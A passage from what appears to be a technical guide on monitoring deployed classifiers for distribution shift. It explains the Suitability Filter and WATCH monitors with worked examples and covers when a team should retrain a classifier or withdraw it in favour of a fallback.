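Between audits, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, offer a test that needs no labels for the new cases:

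1. On labelled data from the original source, train a logistic regression to predict whether the classifier is right, from signals such as its top probability, entropy and energy.
2. Use it to estimate the chance of a correct label for every case in a labelled test set and in a sample of new cases.
3. Choose a margin *m*, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, and compute

   *t* = (average for new cases − average for test cases + *m*) / standard error

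4. Report "suitable" if *t* is large enough to rule out a drop of more than *m*, usually at a 5% significance level. Otherwise report "inconclusive".

The classifier passes only if the test shows that the average has dropped by less than *m*. Suppose the average is 90% on the test set and 88% on new cases, *m* is 5 points, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points in both samples. With 100 cases in each sample, *t* is 1.4, below the required value of about 1.66, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 in each, *t* is 4.5 and the classifier passes. An inconclusive result can therefore mean that accuracy has dropped or that there are too few cases.

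Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images with a margin of zero. The filter never passed a classifier in the roughly 8,400 trials where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. It passed some classifiers after smaller drops, and it often did not pass classifiers whose accuracy had risen by less than 3 points.

The test's reliability depends on its estimates of correctness, which come from the classifier's own outputs, so a classifier that grows more confident as it fails could pass easily. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample of new cases from time to time and adjusting the margin. If the estimates are 8 points too high on new cases and accurate on the test set, a margin of 5 becomes 5 − 8 = −3, so the estimated accuracy on new cases must be at least 3 points higher than on the test set. The filter also can't detect a change in what the features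 imply, such as the new meaning of a cough. In a deferral system, the team should apply the filter only to the kept cases, because an average over all cases would include predictions that nobody uses.

### How WATCH raises an alarm

If true labels arrive soon after the predictions, a team can monitor the errors directly. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, do this with a series of bets. For each new labelled case, the monitor computes how badly the prediction missed and then the p-value, roughly the share of calibration cases with a miss at least as large. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that they are not. A bet on low p-values multiplies the wealth by

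1.5 − *p*

so a *p* of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a *p* of 0.9 by 0.6. Nobody can expect to profit by betting on evenly spread numbers. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold *C*, and if nothing has changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/*C*. With a *C* of 100, that is 1%, however long the system runs. If every new p-value were 0.1, the alarm would come after 14 cases. The real monitor spreads its bets, because it does not know in advance whether p-values will become too low or too high.

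A simple monitor of this kind also raises alarms over harmless changes, such as a younger mix of patients whose risks are easy to predict. WATCH therefore runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. When this second monitor detects a shift, WATCH starts reweighting the calibration cases to match the new inputs. Comparing the two monitors can help identify the cause of an alarm.

| Inputs have shifted | Prediction errors raise an alarm | Likely cause | Response |
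|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | mild shift that reweighting can handle | continue |
| yes | yes | inputs too different for reweighting | collect new data and retrain |
| no | yes | same inputs, different labels | retrain on recent labels |

In an experiment with photographs, Prinster and colleagues brightened more and more of the test images. The simple monitor raised an alarm at the mildest level, while WATCH did so only at the most severe. On three tabular datasets where the relation between features and labels had changed, WATCH took 116 to 190 cases on average to raise an alarm, while a rival method with a similar limit on false alarms took 537 to 803. WATCH's limit on false alarms holds only if the estimated weights are accurate.

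This monitor should receive the audited cases, not the flagged ones, to protect the kept set. A delay of 116 to 190 cases lasts less than a day at 200 audits a day and about six to ten days at 20 a day.

### When to retrain or withdraw the classifier

If an audit finds too many errors among the kept cases, the quickest response is to defer more cases with a stricter threshold. This works only while the classifier is less accurate on the flagged cases, which reviewers have labelled, than on the audited ones. If the two accuracies are about equal, deferring more cases adds work without making the kept predictions more accurate.

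In that situation the team should withdraw the classifier, at least for the affected source. In the retinal-image study, for example, the networks performed close to chance on photographs from a different camera. Withdrawal also makes sense when the classifier still works but only a very strict threshold meets the error limit. A system that classifies only 10% of 10,000 daily cases leaves 9,000 for review, and may not be worth the cost of running and monitoring.

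A team that stops the classifier needs a fallback. At 100 cases per reviewer, handling all 10,000 by hand would take 100 people, which a team of eight cannot arrange overnight. The fallback can be an older model, a simple rule or a list of urgent cases for people to review first, provided the team has tested it in advance.

Retraining is better when the change is lasting and recent labels exist. The reviewed cases alone are a poor training set because they overrepresent whatever the system flags. The team can add the audited cases and weight each one by the number of kept cases it represents. With 200 audits from 9,200 kept cases, that weight is 46. Until labels for the new conditions exist, people have to handle those cases.

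After retraining, the team has to choose thresholds again on new calibration data, because the old certificate applied only to the old classifier. The team also has to refit the feature checks, because once the training set includes enough low-earning women from Peru, the machine operator's record should no longer be inconsistent, and deferring it would waste a reviewer's time.
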